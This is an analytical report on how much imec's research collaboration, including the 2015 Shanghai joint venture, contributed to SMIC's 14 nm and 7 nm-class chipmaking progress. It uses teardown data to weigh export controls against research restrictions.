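In *A Silicon Curtain Is Descending Across the Semiconductor World*, Cytera (2026) accepts that China might steal technology and speed ahead, but warns that breaking all ties could cut Western firms off from the Chinese market, slow innovation and encourage China to "go it alone". Cytera is a chip industry veteran who co-wrote CEPA's account of imec. Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive until 2024, repeatedly gave a similar warning, according to Techzine. An opinion piece in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips reports critics' worry that export bans could lead Chinese firms to develop technology that competes with or surpasses the West's. Unusually, it names imec among the organisations under restriction.

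Part of this argument is that restrictions hurt Western institutes. Companies supply more than three-quarters of imec's budget, so it loses income when it turns some of them away. De Decker and Loiseau (2025), writing for the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, say that companies value imec for its neutrality as well as its technology, and excluding one country's firms makes an institute less neutral. Institutes also lose information about China's chip industry. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell report that Western chip companies find it harder to follow that industry now that they do less business in China, and joint research with Chinese firms presumably kept imec informed in the same way.

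Imec's leaders have repeatedly defended international collaboration. In *Our strength lies in union, not division*, a New Year essay for 2023, Van den hove urged countries to build on one another's expertise instead of duplicating it. He later told CEPA that "de-connecting" the global chip industry was impossible. His successor, Patrick Vandenameele, called complete independence "almost impossible" in *Process technologies are increasingly tailored to specific uses* (Stroh, 2025). Jo De Boeck, imec's chief strategy officer, said in *Europe's invisible hand in the chip race* (Schaefer, 2026) that "full sovereignty for any region worldwide is crazy."

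They said all this while imec was winding down its Chinese work, and Van den hove described the wind-down to the same journalists who heard him call de-connecting impossible. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because he was mostly worried about friendly countries duplicating one another's research. He told CSIS that if the American and European Chips Acts led everybody to try to do everything, costs would rise and innovation would slow. He wanted cooperation "among like-minded partners". His argument supports openness between Europe, the United States and their East Asian allies, but it doesn't support readmitting SMIC.

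Imec's conduct suggests that its leaders valued the Chinese work less than good relations with American partners and regulators. In 2021 its chief executive, Van den hove, told Bloomberg that political strains had not harmed imec's research capacity. By then imec had fewer than five people in China and did no research there. Van den hove had good reason to sound calm, but he described an institute that did not depend on China.

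The rest of the argument is that controls backfire by pushing China to replace foreign suppliers, a case Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell make in detail in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Beijing had pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips and equipment, with poor results because the foreign products were better. The controls made those companies afraid of losing their suppliers. Chinese toolmakers held 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened and 35% in 2025. In their earlier piece, the three say that Beijing used to put most of its chip money into manufacturing because it assumed Western technology would stay available. Now it is also spending heavily on research.

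Another CSIS paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, replies that China wanted to end its dependence on foreign equipment long before the United States expanded its controls. An article in the state-run Global Times, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), inadvertently supports that reply. It quotes the industry commentator Xiang Ligang calling China's self-reliance "an unstoppable trend" whether Washington tightens its controls or eases them. If Xiang is right, the restrictions didn't cause the drive for self-reliance and lifting them wouldn't end it.

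Shivakumar and his co-authors argue persuasively that, in equipment, Beijing had the ambition but Chinese toolmakers lacked willing customers. A blocked sale gives a Chinese toolmaker an order, and the customer's money and complaints help it improve its next machine. Closing research ties doesn't help Chinese institutes as directly. When SMIC loses its place at imec, no Chinese institute automatically gains the members and first-of-a-kind machines that made imec useful. Beijing may well pay for a substitute, but closing research ties alone probably spurs Chinese development less than blocking equipment does.

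People who think the restrictions cost too much can accept that they slow China down. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* concedes that export controls delayed China's access to the most advanced nodes "by multiple years", but argues that each restriction encourages China to build whatever the West is withholding. A restriction might delay 5 nm production by a year but prompt China to build research lines that help it reach a later node sooner. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how much a government values a lead now over one in ten years, which can't be determined from chip data.

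### The view that equipment is what matters

An intermediate position is that equipment controls slow China considerably and research restrictions add little to them. Khan and Flynn (2020), in a paper for the Brookings Institution, argued that without American, Japanese and Dutch machines China would find it "nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced chip factories". Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, despite their criticism, agree that equipment controls have "effectively limited" China's ability to go beyond 7 nm in the near term. Neither group discusses research restrictions, but a natural conclusion is that they add little. In the earlier notation, T(0, 1) − T(0, 0) would be large and T(1, 1) − T(0, 1) close to zero.

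EUV is the best example of restrictions on research collaboration making little difference. Industry sources told CSIS that, before the Dutch government stepped in, ASML was ready to ship EUV machines to China and SMIC was planning to develop its EUV process with imec and other European laboratories. Once the Dutch government had blocked the shipments, the outcome at that point would have been much the same even if imec had stayed open to SMIC.

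The case for this middle position is weaker for DUV, because SMIC had the machines. According to CSIS, SMIC in 2021 needed more skill and experience with its existing equipment, not necessarily more equipment, to make more complex 7 nm chips. Know-how can therefore be the bottleneck, but imec might not have supplied it, because SMIC needed to run its process reliably at scale, which a factory mostly learns by doing.

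The middle position might also be true only for a while. China is reportedly trying to develop its own EUV machine, and if it builds a usable one, the process knowledge SMIC once hoped to gain in Leuven would become valuable again.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to five factual questions:

1. What did collaboration give SMIC? The best place to look is the research company that SMIC formed with imec, Huawei and Qualcomm in 2015. If it saved SMIC years at 14 nm, then losing such partners should hurt. If SMIC's own engineers did nearly all the work, there was little to lose.
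2. What do the 7 nm-class chips prove? They work, but people disagree about their yield and cost, and about how much SMIC owed to foreign help.
3. How good are the other routes? Critics need recruits, papers and teardowns to supply roughly what joint research did, and about as quickly. Supporters need some important knowledge to be missing from all of them.
4. Do later nodes differ? The loss may not show until SMIC attempts 5 nm or the transistor that replaces the FinFET. By then, though, China may also have better research of its own.
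5. Who loses more? Imec has given up Chinese revenue, researchers and contacts, while SMIC has given up a place beside the world's leading chipmakers. Imec may have found new partners more easily than SMIC could.

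## What imec's joint venture gave SMIC at 14 nm

SMIC's 14 nm process is the most direct test of how much a Western institute's help matters. Imec joined a company whose stated purpose was to develop that process, and SMIC later used it to manufacture chips. The case gives some idea of how much SMIC would have lost without imec's help, but it can't show the effect of a ban because no government had yet stopped the two from working together.

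### The 2015 agreement

On 23 June 2015, SMIC, Huawei, imec and an affiliate of the American phone-chip designer Qualcomm founded SMIC Advanced Technology Research & Development (Shanghai) Corporation at a signing in the Great Hall of the People, attended by King Philippe of Belgium. SMIC (2015) announced that it would own most of the company, with the other three as minority shareholders. SMIC's people would also run it, with chief executive Tzu-Yin Chiu as legal representative and a SMIC vice president as general manager.

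The new company's first job was to develop a 14 nm process for mass production, using imec's know-how and SMIC's own production line. Qualcomm described the plan the same way. Unlike an ordinary imec programme, this one took place in a Chinese factory, on a node at which Intel and Samsung were already selling chips. Electronics360's *SMIC, Qualcomm, IMEC in 14nm Process Development Deal* (2015) remarks that companies had rarely tried to share risk so close to volume manufacturing. If imec ever taught SMIC something it could use in a factory, it probably did so through this venture.

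Accounts of the intellectual property terms differ slightly. Electronics360 reports that SMIC would receive all the rights to the production technology the venture developed. According to SMIC's announcement, it would receive only "the rights to license" that technology, and Perez reports the same in *Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei partner with Qualcomm, Imec*. Even under the narrower terms, SMIC could use the process in its own products and for other customers. The announcement doesn't cover knowledge imec already had, for which SMIC may have needed a separate licence.

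Van den hove told a press conference in Brussels that imec's investment was "very, very small". Imec's role was to supply expertise, so the size of its investment is a poor measure of its contribution. Len Jelinek, an analyst at the research firm IHS, told Electronics360 that imec's business was to "sell technology" and that it would make some money if the process became widely used in China. He thought that Qualcomm and Huawei needed the venture less, since both could buy chips from TSMC, and that Huawei might have joined under government pressure.

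SMIC needed help more than its partners did. It had only just reached 28 nm, and according to Jelinek it had spent at least nine months trying to get Qualcomm to approve that process. Moving to 14 nm meant replacing the flat transistor with the FinFET, which SMIC had never manufactured and imec had studied for years. SemiWiki, a chip industry website whose writer attended the Brussels press conference, reports that imec's representatives were not allowed to say whether the process would use FinFETs. Qualcomm's president, Derek Aberle, had strongly implied that it would when he said in the joint announcement that the venture would help China build "capability in FinFET technology".

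The partners expected the venture to help China mass-produce 16/14 nm chips by 2020. The market research firm TrendForce (2015) predicted that SMIC would see the benefits in three to five years, or between 2018 and 2020. SMIC started production in late 2019, so both forecasts were about right. But the 2020 target came from the Chinese government's plan for the chip industry, and governments usually fund the targets they set, so SMIC might have been on time without imec.

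### What became of the company

SMIC began volume production at 14 nm in the fourth quarter of 2019, according to the prospectus for its share sale in Shanghai in the summer of 2020, *首次公开发行人民币普通股（A 股）股票并在科创板上市招股意向书* (2020). That was about four and a half years after the joint venture was signed and four years after the industry leader had started producing 16 nm chips. Production was very small at first. The process brought in 57 million yuan (about $8 million) in 2019, or 0.29% of SMIC's revenue from making chips. SMIC South, the subsidiary that runs the factory built for 14 nm and below, was still in trial production at the end of the year.

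The prospectus also lists a subsidiary whose name translates as SMIC New Technology Research & Development (Shanghai). It does research and technical consulting and has $400 million of paid-up capital. This is probably the 2015 venture under a new name, since the two names differ by one word and the purpose is the same. SMIC set up the subsidiary in October 2014, eight months before the ceremony, which would make sense if the partners bought into an existing company. By the end of 2019, SMIC owned all of it through two holding companies.

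If that identification is right, imec, Huawei and Qualcomm had all given up their shares by December 2019. Imec does not appear to have announced its exit, and neither the date nor the reason is clear. The first phase may simply have finished, or Huawei's addition to the US Entity List in May 2019 may have made it an awkward co-owner. SMIC's own listing can't explain imec's exit, because it didn't come until 2020. The share sale also doesn't show when the technical work stopped. Imec's engineers could have finished years earlier or carried on under an ordinary contract. By 2021, imec was doing no research in China, Van den hove told Bloomberg.

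In its prospectus, SMIC calls its 14 nm process the most advanced example of chip manufacturing technology that mainland China has developed independently. This is weak evidence against a contribution from imec, because SMIC was applying under a listing rule that required a company to have "self-developed, internationally leading technology". SMIC also warns investors that its licences for other companies' technology could expire and that trade friction might prevent it from renewing them, but it doesn't name the licensors.

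### Liang Mong-song and the 95% yield

Most accounts give the credit for SMIC's progress to Liang Mong-song, who was a senior research director at TSMC before he moved to Samsung. Zafar writes in *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* that many people think Liang was behind Samsung's success in catching up with TSMC. SMIC made him co-chief executive with Zhao Haijun in October 2017, and wrote in its annual report for that year that the two would work closely together to lead the company "to reach a new height".

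Zhou Meisheng became SMIC's head of technology research and development in the same month that Liang arrived. She had been chief technology officer in China for the American toolmaker Lam Research and had held management jobs at TSMC, UMC and GlobalFoundries. These appointments changed SMIC's research leadership 28 months after the signing ceremony and about two years before production began.

Chinese press accounts often say that Liang raised SMIC's 14 nm yield from 3% to 95% in 298 days. These figures are hard to trace to any company document, so they are best treated as an industry story that may be true.

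If the 298 days began with Liang's appointment, they ended in about August 2018, more than a year before volume production. That gap is plausible, because SMIC still had to equip a factory and its customers had to design chips for the new process.

The yields are harder to judge without knowing the size of the chip. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random, and the yield Y depends on the chip's area A and the number of defects per unit of area, D:

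Y = e^(−A × D)

A yield of 3% means an average of about 3.5 fatal defects per chip, and a yield of 95% means about 0.05, so Liang's team would have had to remove more than 98% of the defects in ten months. For a chip of one square centimetre, the final figure would be very good even for a mature process. It would be far less impressive for a test chip a tenth of that size, because the same yield would allow ten times as many defects per square centimetre. These estimates don't hold if one systematic fault, such as a badly aligned layer, is ruining nearly every chip. An engineer who finds such a fault can raise the yield dramatically in a week.

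The 3% yield is more useful for judging imec's contribution than the 95%, which people quote to show how much Liang did. A process with a 3% yield makes some working chips, so if the figure is roughly right, by October 2017 somebody had chosen the transistor structure and materials and put together a full sequence of steps for making a 14 nm chip. SMIC mainly lacked the fault-finding that raises yield. But Liang may have thrown out much of the process he inherited, in which case the earlier work was worth less than the 3% suggests.

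Liang gave his own account in a resignation letter that leaked in December 2020. SMIC had just named Chiang Shang-yi, another former TSMC executive, as vice chairman, and Fortune's *Shares of China’s chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020) reports that Liang quit because the company had not consulted him. SMIC said at first that it was trying to reach him. *SMIC’s Shares Dive After Co-CEO Is Said to Have Quit* (Lai, 2020) reports that the company's Shanghai shares fell by as much as 9.8% the next day and closed 5.5% lower. Liang ultimately stayed on as co-chief executive.

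In the text that circulated, Liang wrote that he had completed five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years, with a team of more than 2,000 engineers. That team size fits the prospectus, which lists 2,530 research and development staff at the end of 2019. But SMIC dates its first 28 nm production to 2015, two years before Liang came, so he was presumably referring to a later and better version. He was also resigning in anger, which gave him reason to present his work as favorably as he could. The fall in the share price shows that investors thought SMIC needed Liang for future nodes, but they had no special knowledge of who had developed 14 nm.

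### The engineers who were already there

Wu Jingang joined SMIC in 2001 after six years at a Japanese government research institute. He became vice president for technology research and development in 2014, the year before the joint venture, and held that post until he resigned in July 2021, according to Caixin's *Key Researcher Leaves Chinese Mainland’s Leading Chipmaker* (2021). SMIC named him in its prospectus as one of its five core technical staff, along with Liang, Zhou, Zhao and Zhang Xin, who ran operations and engineering.

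Wu ran research at SMIC before and during the imec venture, and after Liang took over. If imec's knowledge reached SMIC's process, his engineers must have done most of the work of absorbing it. They are also the most likely to have produced the first working 14 nm chips, with or without much help from imec. Wu is much less famous than Liang, and very little about his team's work between 2015 and 2017 is public. The press may have credited Liang with some of that work.

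SMIC also spent heavily on research and development. Its annual budget rose from 3.6 billion yuan in 2017 to 4.7 billion in 2019, more than a fifth of that year's revenue, and totaled about 12.8 billion yuan (roughly $1.9 billion) over the three years. The money covered every process SMIC was working on, not only 14 nm, but it paid for many experiments that imec did not have to run.

Chiang also has a claim to some credit. He led TSMC's development of a long series of nodes, ending with its 16 nm FinFET process, and he sat on SMIC's board as an independent director from December 2016 to June 2019. *内斗再上演*, an article on the Chinese finance site 格隆汇, notes that SMIC advanced from 28 nm to 14 nm during his term. The timing alone doesn't show that he contributed, because independent directors don't do process development, and the same argument would credit anyone who was around in those years,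 including imec.

### How GlobalFoundries and UMC reached 14 nm

Two other chipmakers of the second rank reached 14 nm a little before SMIC, and they went about it differently.

GlobalFoundries, an American company, gave up on its own 14 nm process and licensed Samsung's in April 2014. By mid-2016, a little over two years later, it was making processors for AMD with the licensed technology. SemiWiki lists GlobalFoundries among imec's major partners in 2015, along with Intel, TSMC and Samsung, but years of access to imec's research had not given it a 14 nm process that it was willing to put into production.

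This is probably the best evidence against giving imec most of the credit at SMIC. What imec offers its members is research, and a factory needs a complete recipe that somebody has already debugged. The Shanghai venture was meant to go further than an ordinary membership, so SMIC may well have received more than GlobalFoundries did. But it can't have received anything like what Samsung sold. If it had, it should not have needed four and a half years. (The comparison is a little unfair to SMIC, since GlobalFoundries had more experience with advanced processes and a better-equipped factory.)

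UMC, Taiwan's second-largest contract chipmaker, licensed FinFET technology from IBM in June 2012, developed most of the 14 nm process itself and began volume production in February 2017. That took four years and eight months, nearly the same time SMIC took after its agreement with imec. The two companies that started with outside research and built their own process needed about four and a half years, roughly twice as long as the one that bought a finished process. Three companies are far too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense.

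UMC also shows that a chipmaker of moderate size could reach 14 nm without founding a company with imec. But UMC had help from IBM, so its case doesn't show that SMIC could have reached 14 nm alone. All three companies started from someone else's technology, so none of them shows how SMIC would have done without foreign help.

### How much credit imec can have

The only evidence that imec's knowledge went into SMIC's 14 nm process is what the partners promised in June 2015. None of them seems to have reported afterwards what imec delivered, how many of its people worked in Shanghai, or whether SMIC's engineers used what they were given. The venture still seems more likely than not to have helped, because SMIC was moving to a type of transistor it had never manufactured, imec knew a lot about that transistor, and SMIC had good reason to use a partner it had worked hard to get. But it may have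 done little, since the companies signed the agreement in front of a king, perhaps partly for diplomatic reasons.

Any help from imec probably came in the 28 months before Liang arrived, since imec's strength is in pathfinding. It deserves much less credit for the later rise in yield, which depended on finding faults on SMIC's own line under new managers who had done the same job elsewhere.

If imec's advice cut early development by a quarter to a third, to the actual 28 months, the same work would have taken 37 to 42 months without it, and 14 nm production would have started 9 to 14 months later. This is a rough upper limit, because the fractions are generous guesses and the estimate assumes that nobody else could have filled the gap. Liang knew how TSMC and Samsung made FinFETs, and if SMIC had been struggling when he came, he could have supplied some of the missing advice. Without imec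 at 14 nm, the delay would therefore probably have been a matter of months, possibly zero, and is unlikely to have been much more than a year.

SMIC's own engineers and the managers it hired in 2017 deserve most of the credit for its 14 nm process, and imec deserves a smaller share. Some of imec's contribution may have lasted beyond 14 nm, because SMIC's 7 nm-class processes also use FinFETs and its engineers did not have to relearn the basics. A restriction that began around 2020 came too late to keep SMIC from gaining that knowledge.

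The most useful document for narrowing the range would be the technical agreement between imec and the venture, especially any schedule tying payments to particular results, since SMIC is unlikely to have paid for recipes it never received. SMIC's yield records from 2015 to 2018 would show whether it had working chips before Liang arrived and how much of the process he changed. If imec's accounts show royalties from 14 nm production after 2019, that would suggest SMIC was still using imec's technology.

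SMIC and imec are unlikely to publish any of these, but outsiders can check two other sources. China's company register should show when the foreign shareholders left. An appendix to the prospectus lists SMIC's main patents, and any owned jointly with imec would point to joint inventions. A lack of joint patents would prove less, because chipmakers often keep process know-how secret instead of patenting it. Neither source would show how many months imec saved SMIC.

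## What SMIC's 7 nm-class chips show

SMIC described its 14 nm process in a prospectus but has said almost nothing publicly about its later processes. Outsiders know about them mainly from teardowns by SemiAnalysis and the chip research firm TechInsights. Abt explains in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* that TechInsights can identify a chip's structures, materials and dimensions, but not the machines that made it. A teardown also can't show where SMIC's engineers learned their methods.

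### From a bitcoin miner to a flagship phone

In early 2020, SMIC was already comparing its new N+1 process with its rivals' 7 nm processes. Gu (2020), in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm*, corrected reports that a real 7 nm process was coming and wrote that moving to one directly from 14 nm would have been "an extraordinary leap".

By July 2022 TechInsights had found an N+1 chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. The machine's maker, MinerVa, said the chip had been in production since July 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, put the chip's density at 89 million transistors per square millimetre, close to that of the first 7 nm processes from TSMC and Samsung.

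The mining chip was an easy one to start with because it measured only 19.3 mm², repeated one calculation, and needed very little memory. According to Clarke in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*, TechInsights considered this kind of chip less sensitive than most to process variation. The trade-news item *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* (2022) quotes TechInsights as calling the chip a "low-volume production product" that might lead to a true 7 nm process.

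Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, the phone that led critics to declare the controls a failure in 2023, used the next process, N+2. A phone processor combines general-purpose cores, graphics and large blocks of memory, so it is a much harder test of a process than a miner's chip. TechInsights measured the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, at 107 mm², more than five times the size of the miner's chip. Huawei stayed on N+2 for two more processors. Wccftech quotes TechInsights as finding the same dimensions in the second of them, the Kirin 9020 of late 2024.

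N+3 arrived in November 2025 with the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. The measurements don't support counting N+3 as a 5 nm-class process, as many accounts do. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology, "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

Most of the density gain across the three processes came with the move from N+2 to N+3. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown for SemiAnalysis, reports that N+3 cut the height of SMIC's standard cell, the basic block of a logic circuit, from 252 nm to 228 nm. N+3 also cut the spacing between transistor gates by 9.5% to 57 nm, so N+2's spacing must have been about 63 nm. Together these changes shrink a cell's area by 18% and raise density by 22%. N+3 has 113.4 million transistors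 per square millimetre, which puts N+2 at about 93 million, barely denser than N+1. Between 2021 and 2023, then, SMIC mostly learned to make a much larger and more complicated chip.

### How N+3 compares with TSMC's N6

Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 Pro with the Helio G99, a MediaTek chip for budget phones that TSMC makes on its N6 process. N6, a denser version of TSMC's 7 nm process, uses EUV for some layers. SMIC's process was slightly denser, with 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre against 107.7 million for N6.

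These figures come from the sizes of two common circuits, a simple logic gate (weighted 60%) and a circuit that stores one bit (40%). Both processes space their gates 57 nm apart, but SMIC's cell is 228 nm tall and TSMC's is 240 nm. That height ratio of 1.053 accounts for SMIC's whole lead, since 107.7 × 1.053 = 113.4. SMIC saved some of the height by putting the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate, rather than off to the side as on N6.

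The wiring was harder. The finest wires in SMIC's N+3 repeat every 32.5 nm, compared with about 40 nm in N6. DUV can print a pitch of about 72 nm in one exposure, so double patterning can reach about 36 nm in theory and a slightly larger pitch in a factory. N+3's finest layer is below that limit and needs quadruple patterning. The next two layers, at 38 nm and 40 nm, are near the limit.

To do this, a factory prints temporary lines 130 nm apart and coats them with film, which leaves ridges of film about 65 nm apart. Coating those ridges in turn leaves a pattern with a pitch of 32.5 nm. The second cycle adds deposition and etching, and an error in the first lines carries through to the final spacing. Ahmad and Wagner found likely traces of this in SMIC's wires, whose widths alternate between roughly 21.5 nm and 24 nm. N6 needs only double patterning for its comparable layers.

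SMIC's 32.5 nm pitch is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop processors, but Ahmad and Wagner themselves call that comparison cherry-picked. Density depends on all the layers, and N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of Intel's process.

SMIC's fins are more impressive, at about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6. Tall fins carry more current and narrow ones give the gate better control, but fins of this shape are hard to make and break easily. The measurements come from only a few cross-sections, and N6's transistors date from TSMC's older 7 nm process. Still, SMIC seems to have become very good at making difficult fins while imec was winding down its Chinese work.

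### Why equal density did not bring equal efficiency

The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier and compares even worse on power use. A chip's switching power is roughly proportional to C × V² × f, where C is the capacitance its transistors have to charge, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. If a chip needs 10% more voltage to reach the same speed, it uses 21% more switching power, regardless of how densely SMIC has packed its transistors.

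SMIC's process is part of the problem. TSMC offers N6 customers dense cells with two fins per transistor and faster cells with three, and designers use the faster cells in circuits that limit the speed of the whole chip. Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin 9030. Raising the voltage can make a weaker transistor switch faster, but it uses much more power. SMIC's finest wires may also add resistance, because the grooves that hold them narrow towards the bottom and contain a good deal of barrier material, which conducts worse than copper.

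The move from N+2 to N+3 shows that shrinking a core doesn't always make it more efficient. Huawei's mid-sized cores shrank by about 22% but became 7% less efficient at integer arithmetic, because their power use rose faster than their speed. Its smallest cores became 45% more efficient by the same measure.

Chip design explains much of the remaining gap. Apple's low-power core delivers 20% more integer performance than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 W instead of 4.5 W, but part of that lead comes from a far newer TSMC process. Apple's M1 of 2020, made on TSMC's 5 nm process, is a fairer comparison. At a similar 4.5 W, its fast core does 57% more integer work than Huawei's. It does 35% more per clock cycle, so its clock speed must be about 16% higher (1.57 / 1.35).

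Work per cycle depends mostly on the design of the core, and clock speed at a given power depends mostly on the process. The two effects multiply, so each one's share of the gap is proportional to its logarithm, and design accounts for about two-thirds (ln 1.35 / ln 1.57 = 0.67). This probably overstates the role of design somewhat, because a denser process gives designers more transistors to build a wider core. But phone benchmarks clearly understate how good SMIC's manufacturing is, and a research institute that works on chip processes could have done little to improve Huawei's core designs.

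### Whether the gap with TSMC grew

SMIC's dates can be set against TSMC's in two ways, by first production and by the first phone on sale with such a chip.

| Level | TSMC, first production | SMIC, first production | Gap | TSMC, first phone | SMIC, first phone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years | September 2015 | April 2020 | 4.6 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 (N+1) | 3 years | September 2018 | August 2023 (N+2) | 4.9 years |
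| N6 density | 2020 | 2025 (N+3) | 5 years | March 2021 | November 2025 (N+3) | 4.7 years |

Measured by first production, the gap shrank by a year and then grew by two. The initial narrowing is consistent with TechInsights' calculation that SMIC took two years to get from 14 nm to 7 nm, while TSMC took three years from 16 nm and Samsung took five from 14 nm. But this measure compares SMIC's small bitcoin chip with a TSMC process that was making phone processors within months. Comparing phone chips is better because it uses the same kind of product each time, and by that measure the gap has hardly changed.

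The last row somewhat understates SMIC's lag. N6 was a cheaper secondary process for TSMC, which already had its much denser 5 nm process in production in 2020. TSMC's N7+ process had already reached roughly N6's density in 2019, and counting from that year would make the production gap six years.

SMIC might have been delayed even though the gap stayed steady, and a 2022 forecast gives another way to check. Jones thought SMIC could shrink its spacings to match TSMC's first 7 nm process, giving it a second-generation 7 nm or even a 6 nm process, and called 2023 a reasonable goal. N+3 fits that description well but came out two years later. Jones had already assumed that SMIC would have no EUV machines, so the lack of them can't easily explain the difference. The other equipment controls of October 2022, the departure of American field engineers, or the loss of research partners might explain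 it. SMIC may also have chosen to work on N+2's yield first, or the forecast, which was one analyst's opinion, may have been too optimistic.

### Why the gap can't be divided between tools and research

SMIC lost research ties and access to equipment in the same few years, so the dates of its chips show only the combined effect. In a hypothetical case where the gap grew to five years but would have stayed at four without restrictions, the extra year could have come entirely from the loss of equipment, or half from each loss. The equipment loss could also have added two years and the research loss one, while extra state money and hired engineers took two years off.

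Ahmad and Wagner compare N+3 with N6 to examine the effect of export controls, because TSMC could use the best Western equipment and SMIC could not. But TSMC was also a core partner at imec and had far more experience and many more customers than SMIC, so the comparison reflects all of these differences together.

Teardowns also make the loss of equipment easier to detect than the loss of research partners. Microscopy can reveal signs of quadruple patterning, which SMIC would have had much less reason to use if it had EUV. Losing a research partner would lead to extra months of experiments, or to a poor yield that could have many other causes. Visible signs of equipment limits therefore don't show that equipment explains the whole gap.

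SMIC's pace of development doesn't show whether losing research collaboration slowed it, either. The company took about two years to get from 14 nm to N+1, then four more to raise density by another 27%. It slowed after the restrictions, but it was also approaching the limits of DUV, where each improvement takes more steps. There doesn't seem to be a Chinese chipmaker that lost its equipment suppliers but kept its place at imec, or the reverse, to compare SMIC with.

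### From a working chip to volume production

SMIC has supplied processors for Huawei's flagship phones since 2023, so it can evidently make chips of 100–140 mm² in quantity. Chips for AI data centres are several times larger, and there is weaker evidence that it can make these in quantity. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes SMIC's 7 nm-class yields as poor and attributes this to immature processes, export controls and the difficulty of making such large chips. *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (TechInsights, 2026) judges SMIC's N+3 process good enough for phones but not viable for data centres.

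Outside estimates of the yield on these AI chips are uncertain. In the defence-forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, huemens reposted a news report of a Morgan Stanley estimate that about 30% of SMIC's AI chips work. If that is roughly right, the random-defect formula from the 14 nm case shows how much a factory's apparent quality depends on the size of the chip an analyst chooses. For an AI chip of 6 square centimetres, a 30% yield implies 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, about 76% of chips the size of the Kirin 9030 would work, and 96% of chips the size of the bitcoin miner's. The three chips come from different processes, so this only illustrates the effect of size.

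Huawei can get around some of this by using smaller chips. At that defect rate, if the AI chip were split into four pieces of 1.5 square centimetres each, 74% of the pieces would work. Joining them costs money and ruins some, but TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggests that this method could achieve reasonable yields and large volumes.

SMIC can also make up for a poor yield by processing more wafers. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A standard wafer holds about 90 AI chips of 6 square centimetres, so a 30% yield gives about 27 working chips per wafer. If SMIC made only these chips, 45,000 wafers a month would produce nearly 15 million a year. In practice, SMIC gave most of that capacity to other products, partly because small phone chips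 were better business.

Huawei's output is a poor guide to SMIC's because Huawei also had chips made by TSMC. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 AI processors in 2025. It had obtained more than 2.9 million chips for these processors from TSMC, in violation of export controls, and they wrote that its output would have been much lower without that stock.

They also predicted that a memory shortage would soon replace SMIC as the bottleneck for Huawei's AI processors. But by July 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate problem for China than chip design. Both claims could be right, because the prediction was only about Huawei and 15 companies now want the same production lines. More capacity may come from Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker. According to Ahmad and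 Wagner, the government has told SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong. Its yields will probably be worse than SMIC's at first, because companies lose some knowledge even when they move a process between their own sites.

Cost is the hardest part to judge, because SMIC doesn't publish what a working 7 nm-class chip costs to make. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 doesn't match N6 on cost, which is almost certain given the extra patterning, but they don't quantify the difference. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity and that its net profit nearly tripled to $479 million. Those figures cover the whole company, including its large business in older chips, so they reveal little about the cost of 7 nm-class chips, but they do suggest that SMIC can afford an expensive process for a long time.

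### Whether SMIC copied TSMC

When TechInsights first examined the bitcoin chip, it wrote that "initial images suggest it is a close copy of TSMC 7nm process technology". The phrase spread widely. PhoneArena's *China's largest foundry raises alarm with production of basic 7nm SoCs* added that TSMC had sued SMIC twice for copying, though both lawsuits date from the 2000s and concerned much older processes. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* repeated the claim for N+2.

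If it is true, shared research is much less useful to the company, because a company that copies a process already knows which transistor, materials and patterning methods work and has less need for pathfinding.

TechInsights' fuller comparison still found "many similarities" between the two processes, but SMIC's dimensions don't match TSMC's. Jones found that N+1's gates and one of its key wiring layers had the same spacing as in TSMC's older 10 nm process, and that its fins were even further apart. SMIC made up the density in other ways, such as a narrower gap between neighbouring cells, which TSMC did not adopt until its second 7 nm process. Jones accepted that SMIC might have borrowed elements of TSMC's process, but thought the wide gate spacing showed that SMIC was still struggling with parts of its own process.

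N+2 wasn't an exact copy of TSMC's first 7 nm process either. Its gates were about 63 nm apart, compared with TSMC's 57 nm, and one of its layers had three wires for every two gates, which TSMC's process did not. The differences were larger by N+3.

SMIC could still have copied the general plan. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV three years before N+1, so SMIC knew that DUV was enough and had TSMC's chips to study. SemiAnalysis partly credits SMIC's progress to people SMIC hired from TSMC. They could have explained what a teardown doesn't show, including which ideas TSMC had tried and dropped, one of the main things an engineer might otherwise learn at imec.

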